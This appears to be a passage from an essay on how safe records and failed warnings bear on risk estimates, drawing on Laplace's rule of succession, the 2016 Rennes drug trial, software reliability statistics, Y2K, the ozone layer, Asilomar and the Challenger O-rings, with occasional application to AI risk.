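The clear gauges lowered the probability of the core claim to 17 percent only because they were certain to show mud if the soil was washing away. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober uses likelihood ratios to weigh missing evidence. Biologists who look for a fossil intermediate between two species and don't find one have only very weak evidence that the species share no ancestor, because so few animals leave fossils that anyone finds. Sober also discusses a fishing net with holes so wide that it can catch only large fish, so its catch is no evidence about whether the lake contains small ones. If the dam's only gauge were at the end where nobody expected seepage, clear water there would be almost no evidence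 about whether the soil was washing away.

### Repairs and excuses

After a harmless outcome, an honest forecaster and an evasive one may both blame an auxiliary assumption. Duhem didn't think we could tell them apart by logic, since one physicist may patch an old theory while another abandons it, without either contradicting himself. He left the decision to "good sense", and thought it could become childish to keep propping up the "worm-eaten columns" of a tottering building. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot spent years defending Newton's theory that light is made of projectiles, making one correction after another, then gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although logic did not force him to. Duhem also warned that vanity makes people too indulgent towards their own theories and too harsh on other people's. His standard is hard to apply in a public dispute, where each camp is sure that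 good sense is on its side.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE), proposed a stricter test. He accepted that scientists may protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it, but the changed theory has to make new predictions, and at least some of them have to succeed. *Science as Successful Prediction* defines a theory as acceptable only if it has "corroborated excess empirical content" over its predecessor or rival. LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*, an overview of a talk he gave in 1973, mentions two successful predictions he admired, the return of Halley's comet and the bending of light by gravity. Lakatos called a line of research *degenerating* if its changes only explain away old failures.

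The same kind of repair can pass his test in one case and fail it in another. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an unseen planet, worked out where it should be and in 1846 found Neptune there. Gershman (2019) cites Neptune as evidence that such rescuing hypotheses can lead to discoveries. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, later proposed another unseen planet to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for this planet, which they called Vulcan, but never found it. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

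The engineer can apply this test to her own revised theory. If she says after a safe year only that the clay was tougher than she thought, she explains why her prediction failed but makes no new one. If she adds that the gauge by the north wall will show mud before the water reaches 35 metres, she predicts something the owners don't expect, because they think the soil is sound. Mud at that gauge would support her revised theory over theirs, and clear water would count against it.

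Her repair also works only if she would have given it a reasonable probability before the quiet year. Dorling makes this point against Marx's defenders, who had to invoke possibilities that Marx himself would have thought negligible, such as capitalists reading his book and changing their behavior. If the engineer had written down a 30 percent chance that the clay was tough, she can fairly use that explanation now. If she had thought the chance was 1 percent, the dam's survival should make her doubt her core claim much more than it makes her believe in tough clay.

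Lakatos did not require scientists to abandon a degenerating theory at once, because it might recover. Waiting does little harm in astronomy, since Mercury's orbit doesn't depend on what anyone believes about Vulcan. But the dam's owners have to decide how deep to fill the reservoir next spring, possibly before the gauge by the north wall has shown anything.

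## Does safety at one level carry over to the next?

The dam held at 30 metres, and its owners want to know whether it will hold at 35. Depending on how the danger is spread along the trajectory, the same safe record can make the next step look safer, riskier or about as risky as before.

The hazard might be the same at every step but of unknown size. It might rise in a way that people already understand. Or there might be a *threshold*, a level of capability or exposure below which the catastrophe cannot happen, and nobody knows where it lies or whether it exists.

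### Sunrises, chickens and birthdays

Take the constant hazard first, and suppose that every value from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely at the start. The astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that after n safe steps the probability that the next one will also be safe is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is the *rule of succession*. With no record, it gives a one-half chance that the next step is safe. After one safe step it gives two-thirds, and after nine it gives 10/11, leaving a 9 percent chance of catastrophe at the tenth. Each safe step is reassuring because it counts against the higher hazards, although each adds less reassurance than the one before. But risk accumulates over a longer run, so after nine safe steps the chance of getting through ten more is only 50 percent.

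Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He assumed that recorded history was 5,000 years long and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds would be far higher for anyone who understood what causes the days and seasons.

Bertrand Russell described the opposite case in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then one day wrings its neck instead. A chicken that followed Laplace's rule would be 99 percent sure of its breakfast after 100 mornings, and would be most confident on the morning it died. It would have counted correctly without knowing why the man was feeding it. On an ordinary farm, every meal brings a chicken closer to the weight at which the farmer will kill it.

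In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander treats Penny Panic's warnings about elections as a case of constant hazard. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.00001 percent chance that the Republicans will abolish elections in any given term, and Penny says 90 percent. If that person trusts Penny's judgment as much as their own, their estimate should start at about 45 percent. After three terms in which elections survive, it should fall to 0.09 percent.

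He contrasts this with Fidel Castro, who grew old while pundits kept predicting his death. In any year, the best estimate of Castro's chance of dying came from an actuarial table, and a pundit's failed prediction was no reason to change that estimate. In American tables, a man's chance of dying within a year is roughly 2 percent at 70, 6 percent at 80 and 16 percent at 90. If pundits predict a man's death every year from 70 to 80 and he survives, they have been wrong for ten years, but his risk for the coming year has tripled. His survival is slight evidence that he is healthier than average, but not nearly enough to offset the effect of ten years of aging.

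Alexander thinks he made this mistake himself about Joe Biden. Critics had called Biden demented in 2020 and again in 2022, and each time a good public performance seemed to prove them wrong, so Alexander ignored them in 2024. He puts an old man's risk of developing dementia at about 4 percent a year. The earlier false alarms were not evidence about the two years since he had last paid attention, so the chance that Biden had developed dementia in that time was still about 8 percent.

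### A threshold that may not exist

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a technology has no catastrophic threshold. If it does have one, the threshold is equally likely to be at any of ten levels, and reaching it brings catastrophe.

Suppose there are 20 such technologies. Ten have no threshold, and each of the other ten has a threshold at a different level from one to ten. Their developers raise them all one level at a time. After level nine, nine technologies have ended in catastrophe and 11 remain, of which ten are harmless and one will fail at level ten. The chance that any given survivor will end in catastrophe is therefore 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

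At the start, the chance of catastrophe at some point was 10 in 20, and the chance at the first level was 1 in 20. The table shows both as safe levels accumulate, with Laplace's rule for comparison.

| Safe levels so far | Threshold model: catastrophe eventually | Threshold model: catastrophe at the next level | Constant unknown hazard: catastrophe at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
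| 3 | 41% | 6% | 20% |
| 6 | 29% | 7% | 13% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% | 9% |

After nine safe levels, the risk at the next level is 9 percent in both models. It has fallen from 50 percent in the constant-hazard model and risen from 5 percent in the threshold model.

A critic of the warning is therefore right that nine safe levels have made eventual catastrophe much less likely, and a defender is right that the tenth level is more dangerous than any of the first nine were. A developer about to move to level ten needs to know the risk of that step, and should take more care over it than over level one. A government deciding whether to ban the technology permanently is more interested in the chance of eventual catastrophe, so it has less reason to impose a ban than it had at the start.

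These results depend on there being ten levels. If the threshold could be at any of 100 levels, nine safe ones would lower the chance of eventual catastrophe only from 50 percent to 48. The results also assume that the threshold is equally likely to be at any level. If there are ten levels but the threshold is as likely to be at the top one as at all the others combined, then after nine safe levels there is still a 33 percent chance of catastrophe, all of it at the next step, whereas the first step carried a risk of less than 3 percent. A critic who thinks today's technology is near the top of its range and a defender who thinks it has barely started will disagree about what the same nine releases show, even if they agree on the arithmetic.

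### Does an AI catastrophe have to happen eventually?

How sure a person was at the start that a threshold existed matters even more. If there are ten equally likely levels, someone who began 50 percent sure should put the risk at level ten at 9 percent after nine safe levels. The figure rises to 47 percent for someone who began 90 percent sure and 91 percent for someone who began 99 percent sure. Alexander's doctor was certain that the drug was toxic at some dose. If the doctor had also been certain that the dose was one of the ten, nine safe doses would have proved that the tenth was fatal.

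This is why Alexander's distinction between things that must happen eventually and things that need not is so important. As he states it, though, the distinction doesn't quite separate his own examples. Any constant hazard above zero will produce a catastrophe if people run the risk often enough. Even at Alexander's figure of 0.00001 percent a term, the Republicans would more likely than not abolish elections within about seven million terms. Water is certainly toxic at some dose, but hardly anyone ever drinks that much. A doctor needs to know whether a drug becomes dangerous within the range that patients might take. Similarly, for any trajectory, we need to know whether the hazard becomes high before people are likely to stop.

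The answer is yes for the claim that AI will become powerful. Alexander expected AI to eventually be able to hack important systems, and it reached that level with the Hugging Face break-in without a catastrophe.

The argument that powerful AI will cause a catastrophe needs three further premises. The AI or the people using it would have to attempt something enormously harmful. Defences, which AI also improves, would have to fail. And smaller disasters along the way would have to leave people unable or unwilling to stop. There are arguments for each premise, but none follows from the fact that AI keeps improving. A large enough dose of a drug kills whatever anyone intends, and the patient's body responds to the tenth dose much as it would have on the first day. By contrast, the laws, defences and habits surrounding AI can change a great deal between one version and the next, for better or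 worse.

Some defenders believe that superintelligent AI would differ so much in kind from today's systems that catastrophe would follow almost automatically. If they are right, the danger from AI has a threshold, as the drug's does, but they need a separate argument to show this. Without that argument, we can't assume that it has one, and anyone who interprets a run of safe releases has to say how likely they think a threshold is.

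### The groups in Rennes

Early drug trials are a real counterpart to Alexander's doctor and patient. When researchers first test a new drug on people, they give a tiny dose to a small group of healthy volunteers and raise it for the next group only if the previous group was fine. In July 2015 Biotrial, a research company in the French city of Rennes, began such a trial of BIA 10-2474, a possible painkiller from the Portuguese company Bial. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like molecules.

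ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), which the French medicines agency commissioned from outside experts, gives the doses and the results:

| Part of the trial | Volunteers who took the drug | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose only | 48, in eight groups | 0.25 mg to 100 mg | No serious harm |
| One group testing the effect of food | 12 | 40 mg | No serious harm |
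| Daily doses for ten days | 24, in four groups | 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg | No serious harm |
| Daily doses, stopped after six days | 6, in one group | 50 mg | One died and four others fell ill |

On the evening of 10 January 2016, after the fifth dose of 50 mg, one volunteer went to hospital in a serious condition. Staff gave the other five their sixth dose at eight the next morning, without waiting for the first volunteer's brain scan results, and then halted the trial. The first volunteer was brain-dead three days after the symptoms began. Two others still had trouble with memory or coordination when they left hospital, two went home without apparent lasting effects, and the sixth had no particular symptoms.

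Thirteen groups had suffered no serious harm, so the experts looked for what set the fourteenth apart. They thought a mistake in giving the drug was very unlikely. They also considered a shared genetic trait, but a variant carried by 38 percent of people would appear in all six members of a group only about three times in a thousand. The remaining explanation was the total amount of the drug each person had taken. Volunteers in the fourteenth group, who received 50 mg doses, had taken 250 to 300 mg over several days, while nobody previously given repeated doses had taken more than 200 mg in total. The experts wrote that it was as if "something gave way or swung suddenly" at a particular dose or concentration.

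The 50 mg group was at the highest level yet when measured by the total taken over several days, but not by the size of a single dose, because six people had already taken 100 mg at once without harm. A safe record can carry over from one level to the next only if people rank the levels by whatever causes the harm, which in Rennes became clear afterwards. Laplace's rule doesn't help people choose the ranking. It would have put the risk for the next group at 1 in 15 if they counted all thirteen unharmed groups, and at 1 in 6 if they counted only the four on repeated doses.

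The harmless doses had nevertheless produced useful information. Animal experiments had suggested that it would take 10 to 40 mg to block the enzyme completely in people, but 5 mg almost did so. A higher dose could therefore add little to the intended effect, and would leave more of the drug free to bind to other things in the brain. From 20 mg a day upwards, volunteers' exposure to the drug also grew faster than the dose. But when the 50 mg group started, staff had blood results only up to the 10 mg group. The step from 20 to 50 mg was also proportionally larger than the earlier doublings. The experts found this larger step hard to understand and thought it had probably contributed significantly to the accident. They recommended taking smaller steps near the top of the range, waiting for results from the dose immediately below, and not treating everyone in a group at the same time.

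There was much less to see in the volunteers themselves. Two people on 10 mg a day briefly had blurred vision, but the trial's monitors judged this irrelevant, and nobody on a higher dose reported it. Pink Sheet's *Second French Trial Tragedy Verdict* covered another panel's review of the 80 or so volunteers outside the 50 mg group. About half had shown some neurological signs, but these were normal for a trial of this type and unlike the injuries of those hospitalized. The volunteers' condition alone would have given little reason to stop at 20 mg.

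The accident also raised the question of whether other drugs that block FAAH would cause similar harm, and other companies halted their trials of them. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators investigated for nearly 18 months and traced the harm to effects peculiar to BIA 10-2474. It adds that hundreds of people had taken other drugs of this class without similar harm. Trials slowly resumed, but according to *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology*, many of the paused trials were never completed.

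### What a clean record is worth

The *rule of three* is a quick way to estimate how large a risk could be when no harm has been observed. If none of n patients has suffered a particular side effect, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its risk is about 3 ÷ n. The rule works because, if the risk were 3 ÷ n, there would be no cases among n patients only about 5 percent of the time. A drug that 3,000 people have taken without a seizure might still cause seizures in one of every 1,000 patients, or it might cause none.

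*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that drug regulators now require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. It also advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients.

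The rule of three assumes that the next patient will be in the same position as the earlier ones. In Rennes, 84 people took the drug without serious harm before or outside the 50 mg group, which by this rule would put the risk at no more than 3.6 percent. Five of the six people in the 50 mg group fell ill. The calculation was sound for more volunteers on the same mixture of doses as the 84, but these six were all on 50 mg.

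Engineers face a similar problem with software that people's lives depend on. Critical systems on airliners have to suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how anyone could establish this by testing. In the work by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the engineers have no other information about it. The chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is then:

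t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would need to have already run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Engineers can do better if they have other good reasons to trust the program, but then their confidence comes mostly from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a team that wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but is willing to test for only a thousand. The team would have to believe, more or less, that the program had that chance before testing began.

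Removing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers can sometimes get round this by testing a bridge or dam under a heavier load than it will ever carry. If a bridge holds 60 tonnes, it should hold 40. Software can seldom be tested this way, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs, which often can't be ranked by how much stress they impose. The dam's owners can rank water levels, so they can infer a good deal about safety at 25 metres from the 30-metre test, but they need to know whether the dam is safe at 35 metres.

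In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and judged its basic message still valid. They pointed out that they had never set a fixed limit on what testing could establish, although others often credited them with one. Faster computers had made it practical to simulate far more hours of operation, so the weak point was now more often whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testers would notice a failure.

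### When a perfect record looks suspicious

The 50 percent figure assumes complete ignorance, but most engineers know something about a system they have built. Few, however, could justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the most pessimistic assumptions for one claim about a system may not be the most pessimistic for another.

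Suppose an assessor is 75 percent confident that a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail at most once in 100,000 emergencies, and needs to know whether it would fail at most once in 10,000. The most pessimistic assumption consistent with that confidence is a 75 percent chance that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 25 percent chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000. If the system passes 10,000 independent tests, the assessor's minimum confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 rises from 75 percent to 88 percent. After 35,000 passed tests, it is 99 percent.

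But the tests may not be independent. They might all be unusually easy, or the program that marks them might be missing failures. One pass would then make the next almost certain, even if the system were unreliable. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that when an assessor allows some chance of this, the lowest justified confidence at first rises as the system passes more tests. After it peaks, each further success lowers it toward zero.

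The table applies their method to the reactor system. The middle column adds a 5 percent suspicion that the tests are linked in this way. In the right-hand column, the assessor has the same suspicion but is 75 percent confident that the system has no faults.

| Tests passed, with no failures | Tests certainly independent | 5% suspicion that tests are linked | Same suspicion, but system may be fault-free |
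|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% | 94% |

The middle column falls because a good system that fails once in 100,000 times should have failed about five times in 500,000 tests. A record with no failures is therefore surprising for such a system unless the tests can't catch failures. The longer the perfect record continues, the more strongly it suggests that they can't.

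The decline disappears in the right-hand column because a system without faults would also pass every test, so a perfect record is what the assessor expected. Confidence still stops at 94 percent, since no number of passes can show whether the system is perfect or the tests are ones that any system would pass. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider the absence of faults a reasonable hope for reactor protection software, which can be simple enough to have none. They rule it out for self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning. For these cars, they find that a few failures over enough miles can justify more confidence than none, because isolated failures show that the testers can detect failures and that one failure doesn't cause a string of others.

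These are worst-case figures, and a less suspicious assessor could justify more confidence. The decline also begins only when the record is so long that a good system should have failed by then. Warnings about a technology usually concern a dozen releases or so, and a clean run of that length is not suspicious if a good technology would also get through it without trouble. If the developers expected one release in four to cause an incident, however, twenty releases without one would have a probability of 0.3 percent, and they should check how they look for incidents before they treat the record as evidence of safety.

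### Moving a safe record to a new setting

So far we have considered a system that stays the same while evidence about it accumulates. On a risk trajectory, each milestone brings a new version, and people have to decide how much the old version's record counts as evidence about the new one.

Littlewood and Strigini thought that engineers could count some of the old product's record as evidence for a new one if the two were very similar, but that for software nobody could measure the similarity. They asked how similar, if at all, building a system that lands an aircraft automatically was to building one that carries a pilot's commands electronically. Even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. The only way they saw to rule out such a fault was to run the repaired program for a long time.

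When a system's operating conditions change, assessors tend either to count all of the old evidence or to discard it all, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to give the old evidence partial weight. Its example is a self-driving car that has operated safely in a city during autumn and winter and is about to operate there in spring and summer. The researchers found that 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure were worth about 120 summer ones.

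The exchange rate depends on several assumptions. The car and its software don't change. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because hazardous conditions make up 9 percent of summer scenarios and 14 percent of winter ones. The assessor also starts out 80 percent confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in either season, and wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer.

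Under these assumptions, 200 safe summer scenarios justify 84 percent confidence on their own and 90 percent when combined with 1,000 winter scenarios. More winter driving would add less and less, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

The old evidence loses nearly nine-tenths of its value even in this favourable case, where the same car moves to easier conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates, to future work. The next version of a technology on a risk trajectory is a changed system, and its developers often release it to more people and for more purposes. Before they count the old version's safe record in its favour, they need some reason to be confident that the new version is no more dangerous, and its greater power is, if anything, a reason to doubt that.

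## What if the harm was prevented or narrowly avoided?

The dam's safe year at 30 metres would be even weaker evidence if the owners had strengthened the foundation first. Suppose the engineer's warning led them to pump cement into the soil before they filled the reservoir, and the dam held. The owners say they wasted their money, and she says the cement saved the dam. The outcome can't settle the argument, because both sides expected the strengthened dam to hold.

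Let h be the chance of harm if the danger is real and nobody takes precautions, and let e be the share of those harms that the precautions would stop. If there is no danger, a harmless outcome is certain, so its likelihood ratio is:

1 − h × (1 − e)

The table assumes that a dam on weak soil has an 80 percent chance of failing without cement, and that the engineer starts at even odds.

| Share of failures the cement would stop | Likelihood ratio of a standing dam | Belief in weak soil afterwards |
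|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 17% |
| Half | 0.60 | 38% |
| 95% | 0.96 | 49% |

If the cement is good, the dam's survival is almost no evidence about the soil. But the ratio never rises above 1, so the engineer can't count the quiet year as proof that she was right. To show that the cement saved the dam, she needs other evidence, such as what the workers found when they drilled.

Anyone whose warning fails can say that precautions prevented the harm. Penny Panic could claim that elections survived because her warnings made voters more alert. We can check such a claim against what the forecaster said about the precautions beforehand. If the engineer had said that the cement was too little and too late, she thought that e was low, and the dam's survival should count almost fully against her.

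Other checks need evidence from outside the argument. It may come from people who went without the precautions, from direct measurements of the danger, or from what happened when people later relaxed the precautions.

### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers were going to read the year 2000 as 1900. Forecasters warned of power cuts, lost bank records and, at the extreme, the end of civilisation. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, after the United States had spent about $100 billion on the problem and the world perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion.

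In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas, who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, lists faults that engineers found in time. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire. When a Swedish utility set the clocks in a nuclear plant's computers forward to January 2000, the computers shut down the reactor. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. Engineers did not find every fault in time. A computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

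These faults are strong evidence that the mechanism was real, but much weaker evidence for the predicted collapse, which also required thousands of systems to fail together and people to be unable to cope.

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money was wasted, pointing mainly to the places that spent little. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. In November 1999 a British business group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Those countries had no serious trouble. Prevention can't explain why these forecasts failed, because the forecasters had predicted harm specifically in the places where they thought the precautions were inadequate.

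If each badly prepared country had a 70 percent chance of serious disruption, one quiet country has a likelihood ratio of 0.3. Five would have a ratio of 0.002 and nearly refute the warning if their fates were independent, but they were not. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that multinational companies repaired their sites abroad and that late-starting countries could use methods others had already developed. Martyn Thomas reports that automated tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that poorer countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke.

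Italy had also taken precautions. Martyn Thomas quotes estimates of spending in 1999 that work out at about $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Italy's outcome is therefore evidence of what happens with roughly half the American effort, not with none.

Quiggin replies that computers were everywhere in Italy, and that countries with older systems should have had more trouble, not less. He also asks why Australia didn't benefit from American repairs without paying for them, if that was possible. This is a good argument that Australia overspent, but a weaker argument that the danger was imaginary, since somebody had to develop the tools and press the suppliers before latecomers could benefit.

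Direct measurement avoids much of this dispute. In July 1998 Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at about 5 percent and the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20 percent. His university then checked the systems in its colleges and its hundred or more departments, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators and fed thousands of students. Anderson (1999) published the results in *The Millennium Bug* three weeks before the new year. Some equipment, including laboratory counters and burglar alarms, had needed repair or replacement, but none of the faults would have had a serious effect even if the university had ignored them until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

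Anderson asked what would have happened *without* the repairs, so the repairs can't explain his finding. Other tests pointed to the same conclusion. The Senate Special Committee reports that in late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the forecast to 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.

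The 2000 date also had an early test in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of all failures to come that year. Quiggin notes that nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, and concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. By the rule of three, a year with no failures was compatible with an underlying average of up to three. By Gartner's proportions, that would have meant five or six more from 2000 onwards, which is far from a general collapse. The inference is a little generous to the sceptics, since engineers were making repairs throughout 1999.

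Official reports also slightly understated the number of incidents. The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international coordinating centre, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries.

On balance, the Y2K fault was real and the repairs prevented many failures, a few of them dangerous. The evidence counts against the claim that society would have collapsed without the repairs. Martyn Thomas himself accepts that computer systems depended on one another less than people had feared and that some of the alarm was exaggerated. The Senate Special Committee still thought the spending was justified by what people knew in 1998 and early 1999, but that is a separate question from how large the danger turned out to be.

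Quiggin attributes the overspending partly to the excuse itself. A manager who proposed to wait and repair whatever broke would be blamed if something important failed. One who paid for a complete overhaul was safe, because they could credit the overhaul if nothing happened. In a later essay, *Y2K*, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind in 25 years, and that almost no peer-reviewed research ever evaluated the problem or the alternatives.

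### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to phase them out. Most people never noticed any harm, so a sceptic could tell this story like the last one, with frightened experts, costly rules and no disaster.

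With ozone, by contrast, scientists had measured the damage. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above its Halley station had fallen by about a third. Two years later, researchers flew instruments into the ozone hole and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. Chlorine monoxide is a product of the reaction suspected of destroying the ozone.

Because the world limited CFCs, scientists have had to model what would have happened otherwise. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer…*, simulated a world without any limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, in which production grew by 3 percent a year. That world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67 percent by 2065. In summer, the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled across the northern mid-latitudes by 2060. Over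 the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, so someone living there could have cited decades of harmless milestones before the collapse.

A model is a poorer comparison than a real place because its builders choose the assumptions. For instance, somebody might have curbed CFCs after 2020 even without a treaty. But the reactions that destroy tropical ozone in the simulation are ones scientists have observed over Antarctica, so the result doesn't depend on the model alone.

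The ozone layer has also begun to respond to the rules. The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). WMO ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. A single year is weak evidence either way. The American atmospheric agency, NOAA (2026), reports that weather caused a greater loss in 2026, with the long-term recovery still on track.

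Nobody has tested whether the ozone layer would stay safe without the treaty, and it would be reckless to try. Gaps in the treaty's rules provide some evidence. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research on emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials. Together with space debris, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

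### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules the next year. The riskier experiments required sealed laboratories, or bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

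No epidemic followed. At first this was poor evidence that the research was safe, because the precautions would probably have prevented an epidemic even if the research was dangerous. If NIH had kept its strictest rules permanently, the two sides might still be arguing about whether the research was safe.

Instead, scientists tested the danger. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led a team that put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into the standard laboratory bacterium and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other researchers concluded that this strain of bacterium was very unlikely to cause epidemics, whatever genes it carried. NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of the 1970s and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

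Laboratories worldwide then spliced genes on ordinary benches, and companies grew modified bacteria in huge vats to make insulin. Since most of the precautions were gone, each safe year was nearly as strong evidence that the work was safe as it would have been with no precautions at all. The fear that routine gene splicing would start epidemics now has little support. The same record doesn't show whether it is safe to make dangerous viruses more contagious. Scientists still do those experiments under strict containment, so a year without an accident could mean either that the danger was overestimated or that the containment worked.

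| Warning | Places without the full precautions | Measurements of the danger | After the precautions eased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | Little serious trouble | Real faults, but mostly minor ones | Hardly a test, because repaired software stayed repaired |
| Ozone loss | None, only models | Severe loss over Antarctica, with chlorine as the cause | The rules remain, and gaps in them may delay recovery |
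| Recombinant DNA | Few, as most laboratories followed similar rules | Modified bacteria much less infectious than the virus | Decades of wider use without an epidemic |

The ozone warning passed the most important test available to it, while the worst fears about computers and gene splicing did not. Relaxing precautions is a sensible experiment only where people can do it in steps and reverse it, as NIH could. Where they can't, they have to study the danger the precautions guard against, as developers do when they test an AI model with its safeguards switched off.

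### The O-rings

Sometimes the harm is avoided through luck rather than precaution. A *near miss* is an event that would have been a disaster if chance had gone slightly differently. The space shuttle had several near misses before January 1986, when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the two rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. Two NASA engineers had urged a redesign of the joint in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flew. On several later flights, hot gas partly eroded the rings or blew past them. The shuttles landed safely each time, and officials took that as a reason to approve the next flight.

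The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, attacked this reasoning. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared the joint to a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through a beam under its normal load. Nobody would say that such a bridge had a safety factor of three, because its beams were not supposed to crack at all, just as the rings were not supposed to erode. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

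NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman observed that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. The 24 safe flights before Challenger were weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates. Such a run was almost certain if the managers were right, but it also had a 79 percent chance of happening if the engineers were. The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets was more informative. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought that even with special care a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles.

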